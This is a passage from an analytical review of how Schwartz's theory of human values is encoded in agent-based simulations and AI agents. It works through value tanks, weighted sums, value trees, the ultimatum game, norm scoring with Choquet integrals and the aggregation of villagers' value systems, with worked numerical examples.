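| 50 | 50 | fills the tank from empty | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 60 | 6 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 4 |

This arithmetic explains much of what happened. With universalism at 70, an agent loses 5 points a week and gains 6 from a donation, so one that relies on donations has to give almost every week. With universalism at 30, a donation every third week or so is nearly enough. The universalist villagers donated a great deal, and nearly all the jobs for fishers and captains were taken because the modellers had linked this work to unity with nature. In the power-minded village, attending events added only 4 points a week, which was too little to keep the power tank full. Residents constantly held the maximum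 number of commercial events and held on to well-paid jobs.

A result that was harder to foresee was that more people in the power-minded village worked outside it than in the factory. The village had fewer fishers, so less fish reached the factory and the factory needed fewer workers. The modellers had linked outside work to self-direction and factory work to tradition, and both values were equally important in both runs. People worked outside because the factory had no jobs for them, so an observer who inferred values from job counts might have wrongly concluded that the power-minded villagers cared more about independence.

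The authors call this a validation because the model reproduces expected relations, such as less harm to the environment where universalism is high. They did not compare the simulated village with a real one or run it without the neighbour and sum rules. Those rules only restrict the importances a modeller may enter, and a modeller could have entered the same four numbers without them, so the results don't show whether the rules improve the simulation. The villagers also consult their values every week about whether to go to a party, which is in some tension with the authors' view that values play an explicit role mainly in large decisions, while goals and norms govern everyday ones.

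*Fishery village with values*, a thesis from Utrecht University, describes a similar simulation set in Iceland. One strength it reports is that an agent can satisfy its most important value through its job and its other values in its leisure time. The limitations it reports are that the agents had no norms or goals, and that some spent all their money and could then no longer satisfy their values. *Agents with Social Norms and Values* (Heidari, 2022) later combined the value framework with a model of social norms.

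### Ten weights and a sum

A much simpler design gives an agent ten weights and adds up. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* uses it in AGIMUD, a text-based world that language-model agents and human players share. The weights w₁ to w₁₀ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The motivational score of an action a is

M(a) = γ(a) × [w₁δ₁(a) + w₂δ₂(a) + … + w₁₀δ₁₀(a)],

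where δₖ(a), also between 0 and 1, measures how well the action satisfies value k. The factor γ(a) reduces the score of actions that violate core values, such as greedy ones.

An agent could give security and self-direction a weight of 0.4 each, though Heidari's sum rule would not permit this. Suppose a civil service post satisfies security at 0.9 and self-direction at 0.2, while starting a business satisfies security at 0.2 and self-direction at 0.9. Each option then scores 0.44 on these two values. Freelance work for one steady client satisfies both at 0.6 and scores 0.48, so the agent chooses it. A weighted sum can thus represent someone who holds two opposed values and looks for a compromise.

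The paper describes Schwartz's values as a circular continuum, but the formula does not encode their circular order. Swapping the labels "power" and "benevolence" throughout would leave every score the same. The order can enter only through the δ values, when a modeller decides that an action which satisfies universalism well also does something for benevolence and little for power. That would be the right place for it, since Schwartz's claim is about which values a single action can serve, but the modeller has to add it separately for each action.

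Requiring the weights to add up to 1 creates a trade-off, but not the one Schwartz describes. If universalism gains weight and the other values shrink in proportion, benevolence, which is next to universalism on Schwartz's circle, loses the same fraction of its weight as power, which is opposite. In the ranking experiment by Maio and colleagues, by contrast, the opposed values were the ones that lost importance.

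The formula also does not distinguish harming a value from ignoring it. Since δ cannot fall below zero, felling a forest and ignoring it can both score 0 on universalism. The factor γ can penalise the felling, but it depends only on the action, so an agent devoted to power gets the same reduction as one devoted to nature. The score also does not depend on past actions. An agent guided by M alone therefore picks the same action whenever it faces the same options, and it may never act on a value with a small weight, a problem the tanks prevent.

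In AGIMUD, the motivational score M is one of four terms in an agent's total utility. The others cover compliance with rules, suspected deception and fair contributions. M can never exceed 1, but the rules term is the sum of eight scores that can each reach 1. It can therefore easily outweigh M unless the modeller gives the rules small weights.

### Values in the ultimatum game

None of these results had a human benchmark. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) used the ultimatum game as one in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people reject offers as high as 40% of the total. Mercuur and colleagues obtained 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier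 experiments.

Their value agents weigh wealth against fairness, two specific values that they place under Schwartz's broader ones. The satisfaction of wealth rises with the money received, and the satisfaction of fairness is greatest at an equal split. They interpret Schwartz's findings as showing that the two values are strongly negatively correlated, and for simplicity they assume a perfect negative correlation. The importances of wealth and fairness always add up to 2, so a single number, the difference between them, describes each agent.

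Here the choice of formula made a visible difference. One candidate was the weighted sum. Above an equal split, each extra unit adds the importance of wealth divided by 1,000 and costs the importance of fairness divided by 500. An agent therefore demands everything if wealth is more than twice as important to it as fairness, and exactly half if it is not. Humans mostly make demands in between. Mercuur and colleagues chose a formula that divides instead:

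utility = − (importance of wealth) / (satisfaction of wealth + s) − (importance of fairness) / (satisfaction of fairness + s),

where s is a constant. A value that is barely satisfied now costs the agent a great deal, so it avoids sacrificing either one completely. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, set s to 0.5. With that constant, an agent for which both values are equally important demands about 525, and one with importances of 1.5 for wealth and 0.5 for fairness demands about 743. Under the weighted sum the same two agents would demand 500 and 1,000.

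Rejecting an offer counts as complete fairness and no wealth. The agent that gives both values equal importance therefore accepts an offer of 200 but rejects 100.

Mercuur and colleagues compared these agents with two other kinds. Norm agents do what they think others expect. A norm-following responder, for example, accepts anything up to the average demand it has seen so far. Learning money-maximisers repeat whatever has earned them most. The table shows the first-round results, which for the artificial agents were taken after their behaviour had settled.

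| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 562 (95% interval 547–576) | 129 | 81% (95% interval 76–85%) |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Learning money-maximisers | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Only the value agents matched people on both demands and acceptance rates. But Mercuur and colleagues had tried many settings for the average and spread of the agents' priorities and kept the pair that came closest to the human results. The match shows that some distribution of priorities for wealth and fairness can produce human-like play, and they propose measuring how these priorities are actually distributed among people. They also tuned the learning agents, which still could not match both human demands and acceptance rates, so the comparison is some evidence in favor of the value agents.

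Over ten rounds, human demands rose slightly, while acceptance fell and then rose again. Value agents could not reproduce these changes because the importance they give each value is fixed. A mixed population with about 10 norm agents among the 32 players did better. Most of its averages fell within the human range, but no mixture reproduced the late rise in acceptance. Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable, while norms let it change.

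The assumption of a perfect negative correlation matters little in this game. If an agent's importances for money and fairness both doubled, every utility would double too, and the agent would make the same demands and accept the same offers. Only the ratio between the importances affects behaviour, and importances that add up to 2 can express any ratio. Heidari's sum rule is a far stronger assumption because importance in that framework determines how often an agent has to act, so an agent that rates two opposed values at 80 would behave differently from one that rates both at 50. AGIMUD's fixed total of 1 falls between the two in strength. It changes nothing while an agent compares actions by their motivational score alone. Once other terms are added to that score, the fixed total means that no agent can care more about its values overall than another, although Borg and Bardi suspect that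 some people do.

The experiment doesn't test the value circle, which needs more than two values. It also faces a problem that affects any attempt to infer the importance of values from behaviour, as AGIMUD's agents are meant to do with one another. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave each agent values, norms, and a weight that sets the balance between them. An agent that demands 600 might follow its values alone, or it might split the difference between values that favour 700 and a norm of 500. A second program that observed the agents' play often found several combinations of values, norms and weight that fitted equally well. It could narrow these down by playing more rounds with an agent, or by asking what the agent would have demanded if earlier replies had been different, which took fewer interactions.

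## Connecting an abstract value to a particular action

The universalist villagers in the fishing simulation went fishing because the designers had listed it among the jobs that serve universalism. Schwartz's theory doesn't settle whether fishing serves universalism. One person may fish to feel close to nature, while another, wanting to protect nature, campaigns against fishing. "Universalism" names a goal but no action, so every model built on the theory needs a second theory about which acts serve which values. In 2024, Osman and d'Inverno wrote in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values.

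The most direct way to connect values to actions is to list in a table whether each possible change in the world promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each value. Designers do this in some models of how agents argue about decisions. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* that the table needs m × n² entries for m values and n states of the world, so ten values and a hundred states require 100,000. Two agents who disagree about whether a change promotes a value can only tell each other that their tables differ.

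### Value trees

The alternative, which comes from decision analysis, is to break a value down until each part is measurable. In *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues*, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2011) describe a value tree as a hierarchy that runs from general areas of concern through intermediate objectives to criteria defined on measurable attributes.

*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* formally defines a value as a ranking of outcomes. Comfort, for instance, ranks houses by how comfortable they are, though some pairs may be incomparable. One ranking can influence another positively or negatively. A larger house tends to be more comfortable, and a more expensive one tends to appeal less to the buyer. These influences allow exceptions. The rankings form a tree, and each one at the bottom depends on a single attribute, such as price or floor area.

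In the paper's example, two house buyers both want fun. The first likes having people around him, so he ranks downtown first, then a village, then a suburb. The second thinks fun means being close to nature. They share a value and judge it by the same attribute, the neighbourhood, but the tree shows that they rank neighbourhoods differently, so they would buy in different places. For the first buyer, the neighbourhood also affects comfort, and downtown ranks last for comfort because of the noise. Buying there would therefore serve one of his values and harm another.

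A buyer who cares more about costs than fun, and more about fun than comfort, stays in his suburban house rather than pay $220,000 for one downtown. The more important value decides the choice however small the difference, and van der Weide and colleagues admit that he would also choose a suburban house that was only one dollar cheaper than a downtown one.

Heidari and colleagues put Schwartz's values at the roots of such trees. In one of their examples, two agents both serve universalism by caring for the environment. The first buys an electric car because it emits less than a petrol car. The second believes that the chemicals in the batteries make electric cars worse, and takes public transport. A modeller can represent this by giving each agent a different part of the full tree, so that agents with identical value profiles can still act differently.

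The same act can also serve different values. One person plays a sport to win (achievement), and another plays to be with friends (which Heidari and colleagues count as tradition). People may go fishing because they love nature (universalism), for adventure (stimulation), for money or status (power), or because their family always has (tradition and conformity).

Some branches of the fishing village's value tree are debatable. Being mayor serves tradition, power and self-direction. Being unemployed serves tradition, as does factory work. Giving nothing to the council serves power and self-direction, but a modeller who thinks independent people give freely would draw the tree differently.

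### A robot that chooses a meal

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) replaced rankings with numbers, which lets an agent weigh a small loss on one value against a large gain on another. Their example is a robot that orders and serves meals for an elderly person. The robot is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which means it has ready-made plans for each goal and has to choose among them.

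The robot's main value is to support its user. The next level of the value tree has three abstract values from Schwartz: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The level below that has four concrete values: following the user's decision, and the user's health, wealth and sustainability. The bottom level has four goals: to serve a desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable meal.

The robot can serve toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company, or pizza from a multinational that the authors call evil. The designers attached points to the steps of each plan. Eating pizza, for example, subtracts 5 points from health. Walking to the local pizzeria adds 4, but only in good weather, which has a probability of one half, so the expected net loss is 3 points.

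Each concrete value has a target T and a current level of satisfaction S, which falls over time much as the tanks do. Its current importance is

salience × f(T − S),

where salience is how much the value matters for the goal at hand. In the example, f squares the shortfall if the level is below the target and is zero otherwise. Squaring gives neglected values a strong pull. A value 80 points below its target counts for 6,400, but one 20 points below counts for only 400. The robot works out the levels each plan would lead to, adds up the importance that would remain for all four values, and chooses the plan with the smallest total.

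In the main example, all saliences are equal and all targets are 100. The user's levels are 110 for desire (the calculation's label for the first concrete value), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. A frozen meal would raise health to 60, lower wealth to 73 and raise sustainability to 35. The remaining shortfalls are 40, 27 and 65, and the sum of their squares is 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The table gives the points for each meal and the resulting totals.

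| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Remaining total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal scores best by a wide margin, but Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. That choice doesn't follow from their printed numbers. Desire is already above its target, so the pizza's one advantage gives it no benefit, and the frozen meal is better on the other three values. The local pizza also scores worse than serving nothing, which would leave the total at 9,300. A misprint in the level of desire can't explain the result, because the frozen meal would still win if that level were zero (14,654 to 15,921).

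Another of their results is puzzling. They say the multinational's pizza wins on cost when wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, but the frozen meal is cheaper. Their other two results fit the numbers. The frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important, and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else.

The tree has no branch for openness to change, so following the user's decision cannot count as serving self-direction. But self-direction includes the freedom to determine one's own actions, so it is the better fit if the robot is supposed to respect what the user has decided.

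However, the desire points measure what the user would like rather than what she has decided, which is closer to hedonism than to self-direction. Pizza gets 20 whether or not she asked for it. If she loves pizza but has decided to have toast tonight, a robot that respects her self-direction makes toast, even though pizza has four times as many desire points. Decisions and desires therefore need separate branches.

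Moving "follow the user's decision" to self-direction would not by itself change the robot's choice, because the formula uses only the four concrete values. It would change how the robot could explain its choice, and explanation is one of the authors' main reasons for using values. A conflict between the user's wishes and her health could then appear as a conflict between self-direction and security, which are opposed on the circle. But this requires health to belong to security, and the survey questions about health did not cluster with security.

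### When context changes the weights

Because of salience, a value can matter more for one goal than for another. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a man who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He sets health aside when deciding what to eat, but he can still consider it when deciding how to get the cake, and so walk to the shop instead of driving. High salience alone doesn't make a value important. For example, wealth may be very salient for preparing a meal but have little current importance if the user already has more than the target.

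The designer has to supply the saliences, and a values questionnaire is a poor source for them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared participants' answers to the 21-item PVQ with the values they prioritised in concrete situations. The questionnaire captured broad differences but only weakly matched these priorities, and the order of the values varied from topic to topic. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because a language model translated the situational answers into Schwartz's ten values. But the finding agrees with Skimina and Cieciuch's evidence that people's momentary priorities depend heavily on the situation.

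An agent can also be in several contexts at once, where value preferences may conflict or shift. HPAI-BSC's software project *value-based-water-consumption* is meant for such agents. In a drought, for example, the same person may be a gardener with vegetables to water, a parent with children to bathe and a neighbour who has promised to save water. Each role favours different values, and a single salience per goal cannot represent all three. The University of Bath's *a model and architecture for multi context value aware agents*, which ran from June 2023 to March 2024, likewise aimed to build people's values, conventions and norms into an agent's reasoning.

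### Learning the mapping from labelled text

A designer can also collect people's judgements and train a program to imitate them, instead of drawing a tree. ValueNet, an early dataset of this kind, consists of everyday social scenarios organised by Schwartz's ten values and labelled by crowdworkers. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used it to train BERT, an early language model, to rate a text on each value from −1 to 1.

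They then tested the ratings in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game with human-written dialogue. The program rates a character's description and each possible action on all ten values, then measures the distance between the two sets of ratings. The authors call this distance the action's utility and write of maximising it, but that would select the action that suits the character least, so they presumably meant to minimise it. Even then, the measure would oddly make a mildly benevolent character prefer a mildly kind act to a very kind one.

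The value ratings only reordered the three candidates that the rest of the system had ranked highest. They raised the accuracy of predicted actions from 54.5% to 56.4% in one test and from 55.4% to 57.5% in another with unfamiliar material. Humans scored 62.0% and 71.9% respectively on the same two tests. For dialogue, the gain was 0.3 percentage points in both tests.

Another early dataset, ValueEval, labels arguments with the values behind them. It came from Touché, a series of shared tasks on argumentation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) combined ValueNet and ValueEval with FULCRA, a collection that labels language models' answers, in *Model vs. User*. They converted the labels to a common format and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate the ten values from a language model's internal activations.

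The best probes for three models reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, which means they scored a text labelled with a value higher than a text without that label about 83% of the time. Their F1 scores, which fall when a probe misses labels or adds wrong ones, were between 0.61 and 0.63. The F1 score was barely higher for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (0.63) than for one with 8 billion (0.62).

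Liscio and colleagues consider this good enough for their purpose because value annotation is "inherently subjective and noisy". If annotators disagree about which values a text expresses, some of the errors come from the labels, and a better classifier could not remove them.

Even if annotators agreed more, a classifier trained on pooled labels would give buying an electric car the same universalism score for every buyer. It would therefore miss the difference between Heidari's two environmentalists, which individual value trees preserve. Labelled arguments can also mislead as a guide to action, because a speaker can appeal to a value to support something that harms it.

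Language models now assign value labels too. *The Culture Within* (2026) prompts a model to label a cultural norm with up to three of the refined Schwartz values, but only if the norm states or strongly implies the value's goal. According to the prompt, greetings, dress rules and table manners often deserve no value. This cautious rule is a designer's choice. Because tradition includes respect for customs, a more generous prompt could have counted most of these norms as tradition and made every culture look more traditional.

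### Priorities or mapping?

With the robot's numbers, one can vary the user's priorities and the designers' mapping separately. In the main example, neither pizza can beat the frozen meal under any choice of saliences, because the frozen meal is better on every value still below its target. Changing the user's priorities can only switch the choice between the frozen meal and toast. Toast wins if sustainability is more than about 2.7 times as salient as health and wealth.

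A small change to the mapping can have the same effect as nearly tripling the weight of the environment. If the designers had judged toast less unhealthy and given it 0 points for health instead of −10, it would have won by 6,541 to 6,554 with all the saliences equal.

The mapping can also reverse a result. In Heidari's village, the importance of universalism determined how often villagers had to act on it, and the tree determined what they did. If the designers had counted fishing as harm to nature, the same priorities would have led the universalist villagers to avoid fishing.

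Designers may even choose values to suit the mapping. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, kept only values it could link to visible cues on a page. Its examples include frugality and innovation, neither of which is among Schwartz's ten or nineteen values. It also gave some agents preferences, such as choosing vegan options, which correspond directly to an action on the page. A value, by contrast, leaves several valid actions open, so the agent has to supply part of the mapping itself.

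None of these experiments measures how much of the behaviour comes from the priorities. Heidari and colleagues changed the villagers' priorities but kept the value trees fixed, and Qiu and colleagues introduced the characters' priorities and the learned mapping at the same time. To separate the effect of the priorities from that of the mapping, a modeller could ask several people to draw value trees independently, run the same value profiles with each tree, and compare how much the behaviour varies between trees and between profiles.

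## Norms and shared value systems in agent societies

A value tree can guide an agent that acts alone, but a society also needs rules for people whose priorities differ. Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, report that psychological theories of value are the most popular among agent-based modellers because they have extensive empirical grounding. But psychology typically studies individuals, or aggregates of individuals, rather than what might happen in more social settings. Modellers who want to use Schwartz's values for a whole society therefore have to supply their own way to score a norm against a value and their own way to combine the members' value systems, meaning each member's values and the priorities among them.

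### When a norm promotes a value

A norm promotes a value if following it leads to a state of the society that satisfies the value better than the state without the norm. It demotes the value if it leads to a worse one. Montes and colleagues, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge a norm by the final outcomes it permits. They use a semantics function, which gives each state s a number f(s) for how well it satisfies a particular value. Comparing these numbers with and without the norm shows whether the norm promotes or demotes the value:

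effect of the norm = average f(s) of the final states with the norm − average f(s) of the final states without it.

In an invented village, the harbour master decides who may fish on which day. Fish are becoming scarce, and the villagers consider two norms. Under a closed season, which their grandparents also kept, nobody fishes in spring. Under household quotas, each household may catch a fixed amount per year and picks its own days. The modeller measures security by the share of households with enough food for winter, tradition by the share that keep the old fishing calendar, and self-direction by the share of fishing days that the fishers choose themselves.

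| | Security | Tradition | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new norm | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Closed season | 0.80 (+0.30) | 0.60 (+0.30) | 0.30 (−0.10) |
| Household quotas | 0.70 (+0.20) | 0.30 (0) | 0.65 (+0.25) |

The closed season promotes security and tradition and demotes self-direction. The better norm depends on the value system. A villager who gives tradition a weight of 0.6, security 0.3 and self-direction 0.1 would score the closed season at 0.26 and the quotas at 0.085. Serramia and colleagues order the values instead of weighting them, and select the set of norms that agrees best with that order. Both methods work with any list of values, not only Schwartz's, and neither includes the relations on the value circle.

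Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that most work of this kind is consequentialist, judging norms and actions by their outcomes. This makes it easy to overlook the effects a norm has simply because it is a rule. Someone who values conformity gets some satisfaction from any rule that people keep, and someone who values self-direction loses a little from almost any restriction. A ban on felling trees serves universalism but limits self-direction, even though the two are neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values. Schwartz claims that one action can usually serve both values, but he is referring to actions people choose for themselves, so his claim is a poor guide to the effects of rules that bind everyone.

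### A framework without the list or the circle

Osman and d'Inverno's computational framework takes from social psychology, including Schwartz's work, the ideas that values are abstract, that they guide behaviour, and that some matter more than others. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), a longer account of the same model, traces its design choices to that literature. A designer or a community enters its own values in a taxonomy, rather than using Schwartz's fixed list and circular arrangement. The taxonomy resembles a value tree, and its lowest level consists of properties a program can check. To score a norm, the program checks how well the norm satisfies these properties and combines the results up the taxonomy.

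Schwartz's basic values hold across situations, whereas in Osman and d'Inverno's framework both the meaning of a value and its priority depend on the context. For example, security can mean food supplies in a famine and locked doors after a burglary.

Group members with the same priorities may still disagree, like Heidari's two environmentalists. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. The factory's defenders and opponents can both argue from self-transcendence, so averaging their priorities would not settle the dispute.

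### Putting the circle into the score

*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that uses the relations between values in Schwartz's circle as well as his list of values and an agent's priorities. The model replaces the weighted sum with a fuzzy measure and the Choquet integral. The fuzzy measure assigns an importance to every group of values, and a group's importance may differ from the sum of its values' individual importances. The Choquet integral combines these group importances with how strongly an action promotes each value. Karanik and colleagues illustrate the model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate.

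Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, extend the model to the nineteen refined values and give exact numbers for the relations. For a pair of values with importances a and b,

importance of the pair = a + b + k × a × b,

where k is −0.25 if both belong to the same higher-order value, 0 if they belong to adjacent ones, and +0.25 if they belong to opposed ones. Larger groups add up all their single importances and all their pair terms. The program finally divides everything by the importance of the full set, which does not affect the ranking of options for a given agent.

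Both models choose between actions, but the calculation works equally well for norms. Suppose a villager gives security, tradition and self-direction an importance of 0.6 each. Security and tradition both belong to conservation, so together they count 1.2 − 0.09 = 1.11. Security and self-direction belong to opposed groups, so together they count 1.2 + 0.09 = 1.29.

The closed season promotes security and tradition by 0.3 each, which adds 0.3 × 1.11 = 0.333. It also demotes self-direction by 0.1, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The quotas promote security by 0.2 and self-direction by 0.25. The 0.2 they have in common adds 0.2 × 1.29 = 0.258, and the remaining 0.05 for self-direction adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

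| Norm | Score without relations between values | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed season | 0.300 | 0.273 |
| Household quotas | 0.270 | 0.288 |

So the relations reverse the villager's choice, although neither the priorities nor the effects of the norms have changed. However, the villager chooses the quotas only if k is above about 0.17, and Schwartz's theory doesn't specify k.

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez justify the signs by what agents are likely to prefer. Someone who values power probably values achievement too, so that pair should count for less than its sum, but is unlikely to value universalism, so that pair should count for more. However, this is a pattern across people, and the formula applies it to a single agent whose importances are already known. A better argument for the reduction is that neighbouring values share part of their motivation, which a full sum would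 count twice. The bonus for opposed values is harder to defend, unless serving both at once is worth more because it spares the agent a sacrifice.

The formula also does not capture the conflict within a single action that Schwartz describes. It calculates one integral for the values a norm promotes and another for the values it demotes, then subtracts the second from the first. The opposition between two values therefore affects the ranking only when a norm promotes both or demotes both. If a norm promotes security and demotes self-direction, the two values never appear in the same integral, so their opposition has no effect. Counting demotion is still an improvement on the original model, which included only promotion.

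This version reduces the circle to four blocks. Universalism and self-direction are neighbours, but they belong to different higher-order values and get a k of 0. The three border values get −0.25 with the two groups they touch and +0.25 with the other two. Hedonism therefore counts as opposed to tradition, a conflict that Heidari's sum rule leaves out.

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez use a British election as a test case. Simulated voters with different value systems choose between Labour and the Conservatives, and a BERT model uses a text about each party's ideology to estimate which values the party promotes or demotes. Tzeng and Dignum write that researchers have no consensus on how to model values that depend on each other, especially when those values conflict.

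### Two camps and their average

Villagers who want one norm for everybody have to deal with more than one value system. Suppose half of them are traditionalists, who give tradition a weight of 0.6, security 0.3 and self-direction 0.1. The other half are independents, who give tradition 0.1, security 0.3 and self-direction 0.6. The average villager gives tradition and self-direction 0.35 each, which is not close to any actual villager's weights. A simulation with a hundred copies of this average villager would contain no disagreement.

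| Norm | Traditionalists' score | Independents' score | Average profile's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed season | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Household quotas | 0.085 | 0.210 | 0.148 |

These are weighted sums without the pair terms, so the score of the average profile always equals the average of the members' scores. Choosing by the average profile therefore means choosing the norm with the highest total satisfaction, which here is the closed season. But the average hides the fact that the independents get almost nothing. A village that wanted its worse-off camp to do as well as possible would choose the quotas, because they give each camp at least 0.085.

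With pair terms, the average profile can be even more misleading. Tradition and self-direction belong to opposed groups, and the bonus for a norm that serves both depends on the product of their importances. This product is 0.06 for every villager but about 0.12 for the average profile, so the average profile would give such a norm about twice the bonus that any real villager would.

Lera-Leri and colleagues make the principle of aggregation an explicit choice. According to Tzeng and Dignum, their method can follow different ethical principles, such as maximum utility or maximum fairness. It looks for the group profile with the smallest overall distance from the members' profiles, and an exponent p determines how heavily large distances count. If 60 of 100 villagers are traditionalists, the result for tradition is as follows:

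- With p = 1, the method minimises the sum of the distances. Tradition gets 0.6, exactly what the majority wants.
- With p = 2, it minimises the sum of the squared distances. Tradition gets the ordinary average, 0.40.
- As p approaches infinity, it minimises the largest distance. Tradition gets 0.35, halfway between the camps, however large each of them is.

The fairest setting thus produces another intermediate profile that nobody holds, and it doesn't guarantee a fair norm. Although the halfway profile is equally far from everybody's values, it still favours the closed season, which leaves the independents with 0.06, while the quotas would leave no camp below 0.085.

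In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead sort people into clusters and learn a separate value system for each. For each cluster, the program also learns an approximately Pareto-optimal way of behaving. A way of behaving is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would serve one value better without serving another worse. This approach suits a navigation app, which can suggest different routes to different users. But the village can have only one fishing rule, so it would still have to choose between the clusters. Tzeng and Dignum consider this a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimisation problem.

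In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, language-model agents representing different countries negotiate by proposing guidelines to each other. The program rewards proposals that stay close to an agent's opening position and are acceptable to the other side. The paper uses Schwartz's ten values only afterwards, converting each agent's first and final answers into ten value scores and counting how many stayed the same. On average 56% did, compared with 50% in each of two simpler procedures. Some advantage was to be expected, because the reward favours consistency. The count also ignores how agents rank the values and where the values sit on Schwartz's circle, so a shift from benevolence to neighbouring universalism counts the same as a shift from benevolence to power.

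### Newcomers and institutions in the Dutch asylum system

In a simulation of refugee logistics in the Netherlands, several value systems interact but stay separate. The agents are asylum seekers, the immigration service, the agency that houses asylum seekers, and aid organisations. The modellers interviewed fourteen refugees and consulted the organisations involved. They wanted to give these organisations a tool for discussing how their decisions affect one another.

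For simplicity, the agents have the four higher-order values instead of all ten basic values. Each value has an importance and a tank that drains, as in Heidari's framework. Newcomers can raise the tank levels by playing football (openness to change), taking a language class (conservation), working or studying (self-enhancement) or volunteering (self-transcendence). The immigration service can demand better documents, which serves conservation, or issue a statement that discourages people from coming, which serves self-enhancement. The housing agency can give out travel vouchers, which serves self-transcendence.

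The model includes Schwartz's list of values, their priorities and part of his circular arrangement. An institution's importance scores for two opposed higher-order values must add up to 100, so an immigration service with conservation at 70 has openness to change at 30. Each newcomer's scores are random and independent of each other. The modellers apply the opposition to organisations and not to individuals, although Schwartz's evidence comes from individuals.

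A newcomer's wellbeing is 100 minus the average shortfall across the four values. After 1,000 simulated days, wellbeing could reach about 80 only if aid organisations were present, knew which values newcomers were missing, and offered activities that newcomers would join. Public opinion also had to be very favourable at the start, and the institutions had to give more importance to self-transcendence and openness than to self-enhancement and conservation. Without aid organisations, or with activities that newcomers avoided, wellbeing was only about 20. Offering activities that suited newcomers' culture mattered more for avoiding such low levels than addressing the most neglected value.

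This result partly follows from how the modellers defined the actions. If travel vouchers count as self-transcendence and deterrent statements as self-enhancement, institutions devoted to self-transcendence will almost inevitably be better for newcomers. The wellbeing measure has a similar problem. If the model counts shortfalls in points, a newcomer whose four importances are all 20 can't fall below a wellbeing of 80, while one whose importances are all 80 can fall to 20, so people who care less about everything seem better off.

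When the modellers presented the simulation to the organisations, some participants argued that a language class serves self-enhancement, and others asked whether an action could serve more than one value. The model's description links easier document requirements to self-transcendence in one place and to openness in another. This inconsistency hardly affects the main result, which favours both values, but it would matter for working out which of the two helps newcomers more. The modellers relied on experts' assessments, not a comparison with measured wellbeing, to judge that the simulation broadly matches reality.

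### Explaining a broken norm

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, simulate a society of agents that explain their behaviour to each other. The paper cites Schwartz for what values are and how their importance guides people, but it does not use his values. Its agents have only two values, health and freedom. Half the agents give health a weight of 1 and freedom a weight of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Freedom, which here means following one's own preferences, resembles Schwartz's self-direction, but health has no settled place on his circle of values.

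Tzeng and colleagues simulated a pandemic in which 200 agents move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decide whether to wear a mask. When an agent meets another, it gives reasons for its choice, and the other agent accepts them if it would have made the same choice with that information. The study compared three societies, each in ten runs of 30,000 steps. Agents in the first society disclosed everything they knew, while those in the second disclosed the decision rules they had followed. Agents in the third also gave their rules but left out private details unrelated to either agent's values. For example, an agent that valued health might mention the low risk of infection but not a personal dislike of masks.

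| What agents disclosed | Explanations accepted | Social experience (−3 to 3) | Private information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58% | 0.59 | 0% |
| Their rules | 58% | 0.62 | almost 0% |
| Their rules, without details irrelevant to either agent's values | 60% | 0.70 | 25% |

Social experience combines an agent's own payoff with the approval or disapproval of others. The gain in privacy is unsurprising, since only the third society's agents had instructions to withhold anything. The more interesting result is that the agents receiving explanations accepted slightly more of them although they learned less. The difference is only two percentage points, which Tzeng and colleagues call large because they measure it against the small variation between runs. The agents could also see which value the other agent held, whereas people often have to guess.

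Some norms, defined as behaviours that at least 90% of agents followed, emerged only in the third society. One was to wear a mask in the hospital when meeting a colleague who valued freedom. The agents arrived at this shared rule without a common value system.

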